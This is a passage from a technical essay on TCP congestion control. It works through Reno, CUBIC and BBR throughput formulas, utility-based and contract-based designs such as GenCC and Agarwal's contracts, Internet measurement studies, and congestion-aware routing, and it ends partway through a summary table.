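Rules designed without considering competition from ordinary TCP lost throughput to a NewReno flow on the same link. Rules designed for that competition got 36% more throughput under the same conditions, with 37% less queueing delay. But when no TCP flow was present, they more than doubled the queueing delay. The best code therefore depends on what the other senders are running as well as on the objective.

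### GenCC puts the utility in the sender

Remy uses its objective only during design, and the finished sender just looks up rules. In another family of algorithms, each sender calculates a utility while it runs. It sends at a steady rate for a short interval, measures the losses and delays, calculates the utility from them, and changes its rate in the direction that raises the utility.

Hercules, a recent member of this family, serves applications with different needs. Each connection has a minimum requirement a and a maximum b. Its utility is a reward that grows with its sending rate, minus a penalty for losses and for rising or unsteady RTTs. A scaling factor keeps the penalty small when the rate is near or below a, and increases it as the rate approaches and passes b. A connection below its minimum therefore keeps pushing through congestion that would slow a better-supplied one.

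Rozen-Schiff, Schiff and Schmid (2026), in *Utility Function is All You Need*, had a language model, GPT-5, write such functions. Their system, GenCC, prompts the model for a C++ function, builds it into an existing sender and tests it on a network. In the tests, five connections whose minimum requirements differed by a factor of ten shared one link between cloud computers in Chicago and Atlanta. To score a function, GenCC divides each connection's average rate by its minimum requirement, takes the lowest of these ratios and divides it by the best achievable value. If the worst-off connection gets 40% of its minimum and the best possible result is 50%, the score is 0.8.

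Two ways of prompting the model worked best. One explained the mathematical properties that the function should have. The other showed the model its best function so far, with the score, and asked for a better one. Their gains over Hercules were:

| Scenario | Link speed | RTT | Gain over Hercules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband | 50 Mbps | 20 ms | 142% |
| Cellular | 20 Mbps | 40 ms | 37% |
| Satellite | 10 Mbps | 60 ms | 67% |

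Both methods found their best function within ten attempts. Showing the model Hercules's function every time gave worse results than showing it no example. The comparison behind the gains favours GenCC, because it sets a function chosen for each scenario against one general-purpose function. But when Rozen-Schiff and colleagues tried each scenario's best function in the other two, the functions from the two leading methods still averaged nearly 90% of the optimum. The connections in these tests shared a single bottleneck, so the tests don't show how a flow that crosses several congested links would fare.

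Theorists inferred Reno's utility from its behaviour, but a GenCC sender's utility is a function in its code, which an engineer can replace without changing the rest of the program. The network does not necessarily maximise the sum of these functions. If every sender's function were its own throughput, each would keep speeding up, and the collapse that Winstein and Balakrishnan describe would leave them all with less. GenCC evaluates the functions by a different measure, the ratio of the worst-off connection, which no sender can calculate because no sender knows the rates and requirements of the others.

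### The case for starting from the formula

Agarwal, Arun and Seshan think in *Contracts* (2025) that designers should start from the mechanism level. Their "contract" is a function that gives a sender's average rate for each value of a congestion signal, such as loss or delay. Reno's contract is its throughput formula with the RTT left out, because a designer can remove its effect.

Senders need a shared contract because they can't count their competitors. Suppose a flow shares a link with three others, and then with a single flow that sends exactly what those three sent together. The first flow receives the same acknowledgements in both cases, but its fair share is a quarter of the link in the first case and half in the second. If every flow follows the same contract, the single competitor is sending faster than the contract allows at the current level of congestion, so it slows down.

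TIMELY, an algorithm for data centres, has no contract. It responds mainly to whether the RTT is rising or falling. Once the flows' rates add up to the link's capacity, the queue stops changing and the RTT stays constant, no matter how the flows divide it. Two flows on a link of 1,000 packets per second could settle at 500 each or at 900 and 100. Earlier researchers had shown that TIMELY has infinitely many equilibria of this kind.

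Agarwal and colleagues show that the contract determines four properties of an algorithm in equilibrium. Robustness is how little the rate changes when noise disturbs the signal. Fairness compares the rate of a flow that crosses several congested links with the rates of flows that cross one. Congestion growth is how much the signal must rise as more flows share a link. Generality is the range of rates the contract can cover with signals that are neither too weak to measure nor too harmful. The table applies their formulas to Reno, Vegas and Swift, a delay-based algorithm for data centres. In the contracts, s is the signal.

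| | Reno, 1/√s | Vegas, 1/s | Swift, 1/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the rate if noise doubles the signal | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Short flow's rate relative to that of a flow crossing two links | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Rise in the signal when four flows replace one | 16 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| Range of rates if the signal can vary 200-fold | 14-fold | 200-fold | 40,000-fold |

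A gradual contract like Reno's does well in the first two rows and a steep one like Swift's in the last two, but no curve is best in all four. In the running example, flow 0 gets 414 packets per second under Reno's contract, 333 under Vegas's and 200 under Swift's. Packet-level simulations closely matched the predictions for contracts like those of Vegas and Swift. Designers can avoid part of the trade-off by changing the signal. With router support, the signal can be the longest delay at any single link instead of the sum of the delays, and the long flow is then no longer at a disadvantage.

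Agarwal and colleagues argue that utilities hide these trade-offs. A score such as log(throughput) − log(delay) gives "an illusion of unilaterally optimizing latency or throughput", because it does not show the robustness or fairness given up for low delay. Their example is Astraea, an algorithm trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Its contract is close to a straight line, with the sending rate reaching zero at a certain delay. If that delay is 40 milliseconds and the queues at two links each add 25, flows that cross one link keep sending, but a flow that crosses both measures a delay of 50 milliseconds and stops. Near the cut-off, small errors in the measured delay also cause large errors in the rate. On a 10 Mbps link with four flows, ordinary timing noise in the test equipment starved some of them.

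Small changes in code can also alter a contract without anyone noticing. Reno, DCTCP and MPRDMA all add to the window steadily and cut it when they detect congestion, yet their contracts are 1/√s, 1/s² and 1/s. Agarwal and colleagues also found a 17-year-old algebraic mistake in the Linux version of Vegas that changes its contract on paths with short RTTs.

The paper gives a formula that connects the two approaches. If a signal adds up along a path, as delay does and small loss rates nearly do, the utility U(r) of a rate r is the integral of the inverse contract:

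U(r) = ∫ s(r) dr

where s(r) is the signal at which the contract gives the rate r. This is the step that led from Reno's formula to −1/x. For Swift, r = 1/s² gives s = 1/√r, and the integral is 2√r. Swift's flows therefore maximise a sum of square roots, the case α = 1/2 on Mo and Walrand's scale.

For such signals, choosing either a utility or a contract determines the other. The disagreement is then about which makes mistakes easier to spot. A contract shows directly how strongly noise will disturb the rates, while a utility makes it easier to predict how a large network will divide its capacity.

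Remy's objective does not convert in this way, because it scores delay and changing traffic as well as equilibrium rates. Agarwal and colleagues tested 15 algorithms from Pantheon, a public test collection, for contracts. Six had one, two sent almost nothing, and seven divided a link unevenly even though their flows detected similar signals. The seven included a set of rules made by Remy and three algorithms from the family whose senders calculate a utility. Some of the seven may follow a contract on a narrower range of networks, as two of the three utility-calculating algorithms did when Agarwal and colleagues counted only results from the fastest link.

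The analysis by Agarwal and colleagues covers long flows that all run the same algorithm. It does not predict how short transfers will fare or how flows that follow different contracts will divide a link's capacity. It also does not prove that fairness requires a contract or that a contract guarantees fairness.

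## 2016 to 2026: do the descriptions fit today's Internet?

Most of the results so far concern Reno, which only about one in nine popular websites still used in 2023. The main alternatives are CUBIC, which also slows down when packets are lost, and BBR, introduced by Google in 2016, which relies on measurements of bandwidth and delay. CUBIC changes the exponents in the throughput formula and the utility function. BBR is harder to fit to the descriptions, because its first version sets its rate regardless of loss.

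### Which algorithms carry the traffic

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues tested 20,000 popular websites from five cities between June and October 2023 for *Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby* (2024). Their tool records how the amount of unacknowledged data rises and falls during a download and compares the pattern with those of known algorithms. It identified the algorithm correctly in 96.7% of trials on servers whose algorithm they knew.

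They also list the algorithms of nine large services that together carry about 56% of Internet traffic. Adding up those services' traffic gives a very different ranking from counting websites:

| Algorithm | Share of websites, by city | Traffic share of the large services using it |
|---|---|---|
| CUBIC | 35–44% | 11% |
| BBR, all versions | 6–16% | 21% |
| Reno | 8–15% | 14% (all Netflix) |
| Akamai's own algorithm | about 7% | 11% |

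The traffic column is approximate because one service can use several algorithms. Akamai, which delivers content for other websites, had not published its algorithm, so outsiders had no code to read or formula to apply. Its servers sent at a fixed rate for 10 to 20 seconds, then backed off even though no packets had been lost. *CCAnalyzer* (2024) suggests that Akamai has since largely moved to BBR.

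In an earlier census, *The Great Internet TCP Congestion Control Census* (2019), the same group, Mishra, Sun and colleagues, predicted that BBR would replace CUBIC as the dominant algorithm. By 2023, BBR's share of websites had instead fallen slightly, partly because many sites hosted by Cloudflare had gone back to CUBIC. *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* (2026) still calls CUBIC dominant, while Google uses the third version of BBR for its search site and YouTube.

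### CUBIC's rule and its formula

When a CUBIC sender detects a loss, it records the current window as w_max and cuts the window by 30%. After that, the window depends on the time t, in seconds, since the loss:

window = w_max + 0.4 × (t − K)³, where K = ∛(0.75 × w_max)

The window drops from a maximum of 100 packets to 70, then grows to 87 after one second and 96 after two. It levels off at 100 after about four seconds, in case the link is still full at that size. If no loss follows, growth speeds up again, and the window reaches 109 packets after seven seconds and 122 after eight. This growth curve is the same for every RTT, unlike Reno's.

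To find the average rate, Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025), in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, use a fluid model with two conditions for equilibrium. The window must equal w_max, which happens when the time since the last loss is K, so the window is 4K³/3. And that time must match the average gap between losses. A flow that sends x packets per second and loses a fraction p of them has one loss every 1/(xp) seconds. Since the window is also RTT × x,

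RTT × x = (4/3) / (xp)³

and therefore

x = 1.07 / (RTT^¼ × p^¾)

CUBIC is more sensitive to loss than Reno and much less sensitive to round-trip time (RTT). Quadrupling the loss rate cuts a CUBIC flow's rate to 35% of its former value, compared with 50% for Reno. Two flows with RTTs of 50 and 200 milliseconds split a link 800 to 200 under Reno's formula and 586 to 414 under CUBIC's.

The method that produced Reno's utility works here too, and gives

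U(x) = −3.3 / (RTT^⅓ × x^⅓)

For equal RTTs, this is the case α = 4/3 on Mo and Walrand's scale, between proportional fairness and Reno. In the running example, an all-CUBIC network gives flow 0 about 373 packets per second and the others about 627 each, compared with 414 and 586 under Reno. The purpose-level description still applies, but with a new utility function. CUBIC's designers wanted to fill fast, long-distance links sooner, and the new growth curve also gives flows that cross several links less bandwidth than Reno does.

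In practice the shift is often smaller, because CUBIC has a second mode. If its curve would give a smaller window than Reno's rules would, the sender follows a Reno-like rule instead. By the average formulas, the switch comes at a window of about 52 packets when the RTT is 100 milliseconds. At 20 milliseconds it comes at about 585 packets, which corresponds to a rate of roughly 350 megabits per second (Mbps). *PI² Parameters* (2021) estimates that a large proportion of Internet users are at or below this limit. In the running example, only flow 0 would be in the Reno-like mode, and it would get about 404 packets per second. This network still maximises a sum of utilities, because in both modes a sender's rate falls steadily as loss rises.

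The convergence proof is harder to extend to CUBIC. Reno's average change in window depends only on the current window and the loss rate, while CUBIC's also depends on when the last loss occurred and how large the window was then. Scherrer and colleagues found that the standard stability test, which replaces the equations near equilibrium with straight-line approximations, is inconclusive for CUBIC. Using a more advanced method, they showed that the window does settle, but slowly.

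### CUBIC and Reno on the same link

Flows that use different algorithms can still share one objective if they respond to the same signal. CUBIC and Reno both respond to loss, so each link needs only one congestion measure, and the shared objective is the sum of the flows' utilities, using Reno's utility function for Reno flows and CUBIC's for CUBIC flows.

Maximising total utility can divide a link unevenly. Suppose one Reno flow and one CUBIC flow, both with RTTs of 0.1 second, share a link of 10,000 packets per second. At a loss rate of about 0.0019%, Reno's formula gives 3,270 packets per second and CUBIC's gives 6,730, which together fill the link. These rates maximise the sum of the two flows' utilities, though few people would call them fair. On a link a tenth as fast, CUBIC would be in its Reno-like mode and the flows would share the link about equally.

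### How BBR works

BBR stands for "bottleneck bandwidth and round-trip time". One of its authors is Van Jacobson, and its target is close to the DEC group's "knee", a full link with hardly any queue. The first version, BBRv1, follows these rules:

- The bandwidth estimate is the highest rate at which acknowledgements have come back during the last ten round trips.
- The delay estimate is the shortest RTT measured. If no measurement has matched or beaten it for ten seconds, the sender cuts its window to four packets for 0.2 second, so that queues can drain, and measures again.
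- The sender transmits at the estimated bandwidth. In one of every eight periods, each as long as the delay estimate, it sends 25% faster to look for spare capacity, and in the next it sends 25% slower to clear any queue it has caused.
- The number of outstanding packets may not exceed twice the product of the two estimates.

On an otherwise empty link that carries 1,000 packets per second with an RTT of 0.1 second, the faster period sends 25 more packets than the link can carry, and the slower period lets them drain.

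Google released BBRv2 in 2019 and BBRv3 in 2023. Both also respond to loss and to marks that some routers put on packets to warn of congestion. A BBRv3 sender looking for bandwidth stops speeding up when the rate of losses or marks passes a threshold (2% by default for losses) or when its measured bandwidth stops rising.

BBRv1 does not use loss as an input, so no throughput formula like Reno's fits it. This can be an advantage. On the link where 1% radio losses held a lone Reno flow to 141 of the link's 1,000 packets per second, BBRv1 would get nearly all the capacity, which is much closer to the planner's answer.

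BBRv1 flows can also even out their rates without a congestion price. Suppose two flows send 900 and 100 packets per second over a full link with a capacity of 1,000. When the slow flow probes at 125, the total is 1,025, and the flow gets 125/1,025 of the link, or 122 packets per second. When the fast flow probes at 1,125, it gets 918. The slow flow's estimate rises by 22% and the fast flow's by 2%, so the gap tends to narrow. Each flow's next rate depends on its own recent rate and on how much the others are sending. In the terms of Agarwal and colleagues, BBRv1 has no contract between loss and rate to integrate into a utility.

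### BBRv1's share depends on the buffer

A CUBIC or Reno flow keeps filling the queue until it overflows. If a BBRv1 flow shares that queue, its RTT rises, and the cap on outstanding packets limits its rate. A 2019 model by Ranysha Ware and colleagues predicts the combined share of the loss-based flows at that point:

share = 1/2 − 1/(2X) − 4N/q

X is the size of the router's buffer as a multiple of the path's capacity times its RTT, q is the same buffer in packets, and N is the number of BBR flows. On a 50 Mbps link with an RTT of 30 milliseconds, a single BBRv1 flow should get all of the capacity at X = 1, 77% at X = 2, 63% at X = 4 and 53% at X = 16, or somewhat less because it pauses to measure delay. The number of competing CUBIC flows does not appear in the formula, so one BBRv1 flow should get 77% at X = 2 whether it faces one CUBIC flow or ten.

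Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues tested this on real machines in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (2025). They ran varying numbers of BBR flows against a single CUBIC or Reno flow on links of 10 and 50 Mbps, with seven buffer sizes from X = 1 to X = 64. They analysed only the last 200 or 400 seconds of each 1,000-second run. For BBRv1, the model's typical error was about 7 percentage points. BBRv1 took more than an equal share with small buffers and less with large ones.

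BBRv1 therefore has a mechanism-level description in this setting, but its inputs are the buffer size and the number of BBR flows. A purpose-level description fits less well. Replacing a small buffer with a large one changes how the flows divide the link, even though the link's capacity and the senders' code stay the same, and a utility function fixed in advance cannot reproduce that change. BBRv1 and CUBIC also respond to different measurements, and Tang and colleagues found that a network may have no single objective when senders do this.

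The newer versions behaved differently in the same tests. BBRv2 usually got less than an equal share, though it did better against Reno in large buffers. BBRv3 came close to an equal share in small buffers. In large ones, it got less than CUBIC but did better against Reno. Neither the model above nor a fluid model of BBRv2 predicted its shares well. When all the flows on a link used BBRv3, they divided the capacity fairly evenly at every buffer size. Some utility function might describe a network of only BBRv3 flows, but these tests used a single bottleneck, so they could not show how much capacity a flow crossing two full links would get.

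### Rates that do not settle

Scherrer and colleagues ran ten flows over an emulated 100 Mbps link, in every mixture of BBRv1 and CUBIC. The RTT without queues was 40 milliseconds, and the buffer was 1.5 times the product of capacity and RTT. BBRv1 flows got more than their proportional share, especially when they were in the minority. With one to five BBRv1 flows, the rates swung up and down throughout the two-minute tests.

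The swings occur because BBR pauses to measure delay and CUBIC does not. If CUBIC's window is large during a pause, some of its packets stay in the queue and BBR overestimates the delay. In one test the estimate was 34% too high, at about 54 milliseconds instead of 40. The RTT in these tests is 100 milliseconds when the buffer is full. If the delay estimate is correct, BBR's cap limits it to 2 × 40/100 = 80% of its own bandwidth estimate. Its measured bandwidth then falls, and so does its rate. With an estimate of 54 milliseconds, the cap allows about 107%, so BBR can probe above its bandwidth estimate and reduce CUBIC's share. By the next pause CUBIC's window is small, so the queue empties, the delay estimate is correct again and CUBIC recovers.

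Scherrer and colleagues use the fluid equations to prove when such swings must occur between one flow of each kind, and they find that ordinary networks often meet the conditions. The equations have an equilibrium, but the flows move away from it, so a planner's solution would not predict the rates even if someone found utilities that matched that equilibrium. The rules still explain every swing, but average formulas lose accuracy, and models that assume steady rates predicted these results less well than a simulation of the fluid equations. Sarpkaya and colleagues found the opposite ranking, but mostly for many BBR flows against one CUBIC or Reno flow, over longer runs and a wider range of buffers.

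The most recent tests show that BBRv3 reduces the harm to CUBIC but does not remove it. Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, measure harm as the throughput CUBIC loses beyond what it would lose under equal sharing. On links of about 25 Mbps with short RTTs, where BBRv1 did the most damage, the worst predicted harm was 81% lower with BBRv3 than with BBRv1. On fast links with long RTTs, it hardly changed. In one test, a CUBIC flow shared a 200 Mbps link with two BBRv3 flows, with an RTT of 160 milliseconds and a buffer 0.75 times the product of capacity and RTT. The CUBIC flow averaged 23 Mbps over the three-minute test but only 4 Mbps once the rates had settled. An equal share would have been 67 Mbps. Zeynali, Weyulu and colleagues (2024), in *BBRv3 in the public Internet*, found that with router marking switched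 on, a single BBRv3 flow could take more than 99% of a link it shared with five CUBIC flows.

### Buffers too small or too large for the old formula

Mathis and Mahdavi's 2019 paper *Deprecating The TCP Macroscopic Model* argues that the throughput formula assumes fairly large buffers, because it describes Jacobson's 1988 algorithms, which need them to work as intended. When a lone Reno flow halves its window, queued packets must keep the link busy until the window has grown back. On a link of 1,000 packets per second with an RTT of 0.1 second, that takes a buffer of about 100 packets. With almost no buffer, the window swings between 50 and 100 packets, and a quarter of the capacity goes unused.

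On a link of 100 gigabits per second with the same RTT, the buffer would need about 1.25 gigabytes of very fast memory, though a much smaller buffer can be enough when many flows halve their windows at different times. Mathis and Mahdavi argue that advances in chips have made such large buffers uneconomical, and that BBR generally doesn't need them because it spaces out its packets using its own bandwidth estimate. Their argument holds for BBR traffic, but they were premature in expecting the formula to become completely obsolete soon. Netflix was still using Reno in 2023, and CUBIC has its own loss formula.

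Mobile networks have the opposite problem. Their base stations have buffers so deep that a sender may never overflow them. *TCP ROCCET* (Prause and Akselrod, 2025) shows a 60-second CUBIC transfer over 5G with just two losses, both in the first seven seconds and neither due to congestion. For nearly the whole transfer, the window stayed fixed at too large a size, and the excess packets sat in the buffer. Linux had stopped increasing the window because it classified the application as supplying too little data to fill it. The returning acknowledgements set the sending rate. The code explains this behaviour, but the loss formula does not, because the loss rate no longer indicates how full the link is. Loss also cannot be the link's price if the link is full and drops nothing.

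### How often do flows compete?

The three descriptions matter most when several flows want more capacity than a link has, which some researchers doubt is common. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention* (Brown, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) proposes that competition between congestion control algorithms seldom determines how fast a flow goes. Such competition requires at least two flows to share a bottleneck and the same queue there, and both must last long enough and have enough data to send. Internet providers often keep the links between networks below 60 or 70% full. They also cap each customer's speed and keep customers' traffic apart. Flows can still compete on a customer's own connection, but most flows there are short or, like video streams, need only a limited rate.

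As a first test, Brown and colleagues examined user-run speed tests from June 2023. Of 4,133 flows with enough data, the application or the receiver had limited 4,008, and another 90 had probably crossed mobile networks, where base stations separate users. That left 35, fewer than 1%. But they excluded a flow if the application or receiver had limited it at any point, and they acknowledge that they cannot rule out competition from such records. They also cite an older study in which just under 40% of recorded traffic was free of such limits. Because that figure is a share of traffic rather than of flows, it is probably the better guide to how much data competition could affect.

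How widely the long-run formulas apply also depends on whether one counts flows or traffic. Ahmad and Wu, in *Measuring characteristics of TCP connections at Internet scale*, sampled 1% of web connections to Cloudflare over nine days in October 2025. Half of them carried 12 response packets or fewer, and 90% carried no more than 107. Mathis and colleagues thought a flow might need 1,000 or so to settle down, so the throughput formula is of no use for most connections. But the average was about 240 packets, which means that the largest tenth of connections carried at least 60% of the packets.

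The purpose-level description is still true when applications limit their own sending rates. If each flow in the running example were a video stream that needed 400 packets per second, each link would carry 800, nothing would be lost and both prices would be zero. Every stream would get all it could use, which is also what a planner would choose. But anyone could predict those rates from the streams' needs, without a theory of congestion control. The loss formula would not apply, since the window would no longer limit the rate.

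With fair queueing, a router keeps a separate queue for each flow and serves the queues in turn. If both routers in the running example did this, each flow would get 500 packets per second whether it ran Reno, CUBIC or BBR, as long as it sent enough. The network would then have max-min fairness as a purpose, but a designer would have chosen that purpose, so it would not be emergent.

Some access networks do not separate flows in this way. *Characterizing the Configuration of Starlink Queuing* (2026) reports a test where BBRv1 flows joined ten CUBIC flows on one satellite connection. The flows shared the capacity too unevenly for the connection to have been using fair queueing between flows, so a user's own downloads can still compete with each other there. On a deliberately slow link, Mishra and colleagues also saw a CUBIC flow carrying a banner advertisement slow down the BBR flow carrying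 the video on the same Apple TV page. *Prudentia* (Philip, Athapathu and colleagues, 2024) made popular services compete on one link and found that a file-sharing service could leave another application with 16% of its fair share.

Some newer routers bring real links closer to the theory. Ledesma and Livingood (2025) report in *Interplay Between CCAs and Speed Tests* that by July 2025 the American provider Comcast had equipment in more than 7.5 million homes that starts dropping packets at random before the queue is full. Random drops make loss rates more nearly equal across the flows on a link, as the derivation of the maximum assumes. These homes also have a second queue for traffic that needs short delays. Ware and colleagues searched for the worst conflicts between CUBIC and an algorithm designed for such a queue. The highest harm they found to either side's long flows was 0.26, while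 BBR's worst was 0.81 on the same scale.

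## Which description answers which question

When every flow on a network runs Reno, all three descriptions can be true at once, but which one is most useful depends on the question. Using the wrong one can lead an engineer to calculate a wrong number or look for a fault in the wrong place.

### Why did the page stall, and how fast should it load?

Suppose a web page of ten packets takes more than a second to arrive over a path with an RTT of 0.1 second. A likely cause is that the network dropped the last packet. If so, no later packets arrive to produce duplicate acknowledgements, and the sender has to wait for its retransmission timer to expire.

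*Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer* (Paxson, Allman and colleagues, 2011) contains the rules for the timer. After the first RTT measurement, the usual calculation gives 0.3 second here, but the standard recommends rounding any value below one second up to one second, to avoid resending packets that are merely late.

A long flow can stall in the same way, for example if the network drops a packet that the sender has just resent. The planner's solution doesn't explain the stall. Flow 1's rate in the best split is still 586 packets per second, because the links and the other flows have not changed. An engineer who assumed that every change in a flow's rate reflects a new optimum would look in vain for a new competing flow or a slower link.

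The time the page takes without any losses also depends on the code. Allman and colleagues let a sender start with three packets of the usual size. If the receiver acknowledges every second packet, the sender can transmit three packets in the first round trip, three in the second and the last four in the third, so the page takes 0.3 second. Chu, Dukkipati and colleagues (2013), in *Increasing TCP's Initial Window*, proposed starting with ten packets, which would cut this to 0.1 second. (Both figures leave out the time needed to open the connection.)

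The throughput formula gives a much shorter time. At link a's loss rate of 0.058%, it gives 586 packets per second, so ten packets would take 0.017 second, less than a fifth of a round trip. The formula does not describe slow start, and this page finishes loading before the sender leaves slow start. Quadrupling the loss rate lowers the chance that all ten packets get through from 99.4% to 97.7%. Whenever they do, the loading time is the same, although the formula implies it would double. Raising the initial window from three packets to ten makes this page load three times as fast, but the initial window appears in neither the formula nor the utility function.

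### What does a flow lose when its RTT doubles?

If a company moves a server farther from its users and the RTT doubles, the flow's rate halves at the same loss rate, according to the formula. Someone who read only the code might expect no change, since distance doesn't appear anywhere in it.

The loss rate stays about the same only if the flow is a small part of the traffic. Suppose 100 flows share a link and each gets 500 packets per second. If one flow's RTT doubles, its rate falls to 251, almost exactly half. If only two flows share a link at 500 each and one flow's RTT doubles, its rate falls only to 333, because the loss rate drops as it slows down.

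In the running example, doubling flow 1's RTT reduces its throughput even less. The change cuts flow 1's weight in the total utility to a quarter, so its utility becomes −50/x. In the new best split, flow 1 gets 528 packets per second, only 10% less than before. The loss rate on link a falls from 0.058% to 0.018%, which makes up for most of the longer RTT. Flow 0 speeds up to 472 packets per second, and flow 2 slows to 528 although its own RTT has not changed. The formula holds for all three flows at the new loss rates, but someone who used it with the old loss rate would predict 293 for flow 1.

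### Who gains from a wider link?

Suppose an operator widens link a from 1,000 to 1,100 packets per second. Both links stay full, so if flow 0 gets x₀, flow 1 gets 1,100 − x₀ and flow 2 gets 1,000 − x₀. The total utility is

−200/x₀ − 200/(1,100 − x₀) − 200/(1,000 − x₀)

It is largest where its slope is zero:

1/x₀² = 1/(1,100 − x₀)² + 1/(1,000 − x₀)²

At the old rate of 414 the left side is larger, so flow 0 should get more. The two sides balance at about 432. Putting the new rates into each flow's utility slope, 200/x², gives the new prices:

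| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price (loss rate) of link a | 0.058% | 0.045% |
| Price of link b | 0.058% | 0.062% |
| Price of flow 0's whole path | 0.117% | 0.107% |
| Flow 0, packets per second | 414 | 432 |
| Flow 1 | 586 | 668 |
| Flow 2 | 586 | 568 |

The extra capacity lowers the price of link a, so flows 0 and 1 both speed up. Flow 0 also crosses link b, where its extra 18 packets per second raise the price, so flow 2 slows down by the same amount.

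An engineer who looked only at flow 2's sender would see it halving its window more often. The capacity and number of flows on link b are unchanged, so the cause would be hard to find there. The formula with the old loss rates would give the old rates for all three flows, despite the operator's change.

Wang (2005), in *A Theoretical Study of Internet Congestion Control*, derives a general rule for how rates respond to small changes in capacity. Here, it implies that one more packet per second of capacity on link a adds 0.79 packets per second to flow 1 and 0.21 to flow 0, and takes 0.21 from flow 2. Scaling this up to 100 packets per second gives gains of 79 and 21 instead of the actual 82 and 18, because the response changes as the link's capacity grows.

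An operator cannot use the maximum to predict how soon the flows will reach their new rates. Flow 1's average window has to grow from about 59 packets to 67. Since Reno adds one packet per round trip, this takes at least 0.8 second, and longer if losses interrupt the growth.

The network is also not maximising the number of packets it delivers. Extra capacity raises the total by 82 packets per second in the running example, and Wang proves that it never lowers the total when only two links are full. But it can lower the total when more links are full. In a network of the shape Wang uses, four links can carry 1,000 packets per second each, and each has its own flow. A fifth link can carry only 100. One long flow crosses the first two links and the fifth, and another crosses the third, fourth and fifth.

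| Capacity of fifth link | Each long flow | Each short flow | Packets delivered per second | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 950 | 3,900 | −8.84 |
| 110 | 55 | 945 | 3,890 | −8.12 |

Each extra packet of a long flow displaces one packet on each of two other links, so the network delivers less. Total utility still rises because the long flows are so slow that a small increase in their rates adds a lot of utility. *Counter-intuitive throughput behaviors in networks under end-to-end control* adds that the number of packets delivered can fall even when every link gains the same amount of capacity. Wang shows that if every link's capacity instead grows by the same percentage, every flow speeds up by that percentage.

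### Should distant flows get less?

One can see from the code why flows with long RTTs get less, but not whether they should.

The purpose-level description at least lets us ask precisely whether a flow with twice the RTT should have a quarter of the weight in total utility. It would be circular to defend Reno's weights by saying that they maximise that total, since they come from Reno's behaviour.

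Distant flows tend to use more links, which is one argument for giving them less. But every full link a flow crosses already reduces its rate, and Reno's weighting reduces a distant flow's rate further. Floyd's simulations showed that long connections through several congested routers could get very little throughput. Floyd called this throughput "unacceptably low", which combines a simulation result with a judgement about what is acceptable.

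Any answer also has to fit within the capacity of the links. Shah and Wischik mention the popular view that someone who has paid for 8 megabits per second should get 8, and ask which possible allocation that would be. If the three users in the running example had each paid for 600 packets per second, no allocation could satisfy them all, because two flows would need 1,200 on a link that carries 1,000.

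Whether a fairer objective reduces the number of packets delivered depends on the network. It does in the running example, and people often assume it always does. But Wang found a network of five links where making the objective fairer, beyond a certain point, increases the number delivered, though by less than 0.1%.

### Changing the code changes the objective

If flow 0 pauses briefly and then resumes, the rates return to 414 and 586. However, the network would not resist an attempt to change what it maximises.

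Suppose someone reprograms flow 0's sender to add four packets per round trip instead of one. In the fluid model, its gains and losses now balance when 4 = pw²/2, so at any loss rate its window is twice Reno's. Its utility becomes −800/x. At the new maximum, flow 0 gets 586 packets per second and the other two flows get 414 each, the reverse of the original split.

Measured by the original utilities, the total has fallen from −1.166 to −1.307. No sender reacts to the fall, and flows 1 and 2 just follow their own rules at the higher loss rate. To predict the effect of changing the code, an engineer has to derive the new formula and the new maximum from the new code.

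### Rates adjust, but routes do not

TCP senders also use the routes that routers choose. Routers usually add up a fixed weight for each link and take the path with the lowest total. If a link next to link a stood idle, Reno would not move flow 1 to it, however much that would raise total utility.

A Caltech group that included Steven Low and John Doyle studied whether TCP and shortest-path routing could together maximize total utility if routers used congestion prices as link costs. *Can Shortest-path Routing and TCP Maximize Utility* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2002) found that in general they cannot. With fixed routes, finding the best rates is easy because total utility has a single peak. If each flow must also choose a single path, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

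Their proof turns a known hard problem into a routing problem. Suppose four flows end in links that carry 300, 400, 500 and 600 packets per second. Each flow must first pass through one of two routers, and the link to each router carries 900. Every flow can fill its last link only if the flows can be split into two groups whose last links total 900 each. That is easy here, since 300 and 600 make one group and 400 and 500 make the other. With hundreds of flows and arbitrary capacities, deciding whether such a split exists can take an enormous amount of computation.

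*Cross-Layer Optimization in TCP/IP networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2005) models a network in which TCP settles on a set of rates and prices, the routers move each flow to the path with the lowest price, and the cycle repeats. If this process reaches an equilibrium, the rates and routes together maximise total utility. But an equilibrium exists only if the flows would gain nothing by splitting their traffic over several paths.

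A single flow with a choice of two links, each carrying 1,000 packets per second, has no equilibrium. The link it uses fills up and has a congestion price above zero, while the empty link's price is zero, so the routers move the flow to the empty link at every update. The flow never gets more than 1,000 packets per second, while one that could use both links at once would get 2,000.

Routes may not converge to an equilibrium even when one exists. Suppose ten computers on a ring all send to an eleventh, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and the last link in each direction carries 1,000 packets per second. The best arrangement is five flows each way, at 200 packets per second each. If six go clockwise and four anticlockwise, the clockwise link has the higher congestion price, so all ten flows move to the anticlockwise link and get 100 each. The clockwise link is then empty and its price is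 zero, so they all move back at the next update. Wang and colleagues proved that the flows on such a ring keep switching direction together forever unless they start split five and five.

Adding a fixed cost to each link, such as its delay, can stop the swings if prices have a small enough weight, but it may also keep traffic off the best routes and lower total utility. Wang and colleagues calculated the effect on a random network of 30 nodes and 60 flows. Routing became unstable when the weight on prices reached about 10. Average utility continued to rise at somewhat higher weights, but at the highest weights it fell below what fixed routes achieved.

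The proof of this trade-off covers only the ring, and the model ignores short flows and random variation in traffic. The group also found that routes need not respond to congestion if an operator with a fixed budget chooses every link's capacity to maximise total utility. In that case, fixed single-path routes do as well as any others.

The table lists the description to use for each question, and the conditions for a reliable answer.

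| Question | Description | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Why did a transfer stall for a second? | Code | The sender uses the standard's minimum timer |
| How fast does a ten-packet page load? | Code | The initial window is known and no packet is lost |
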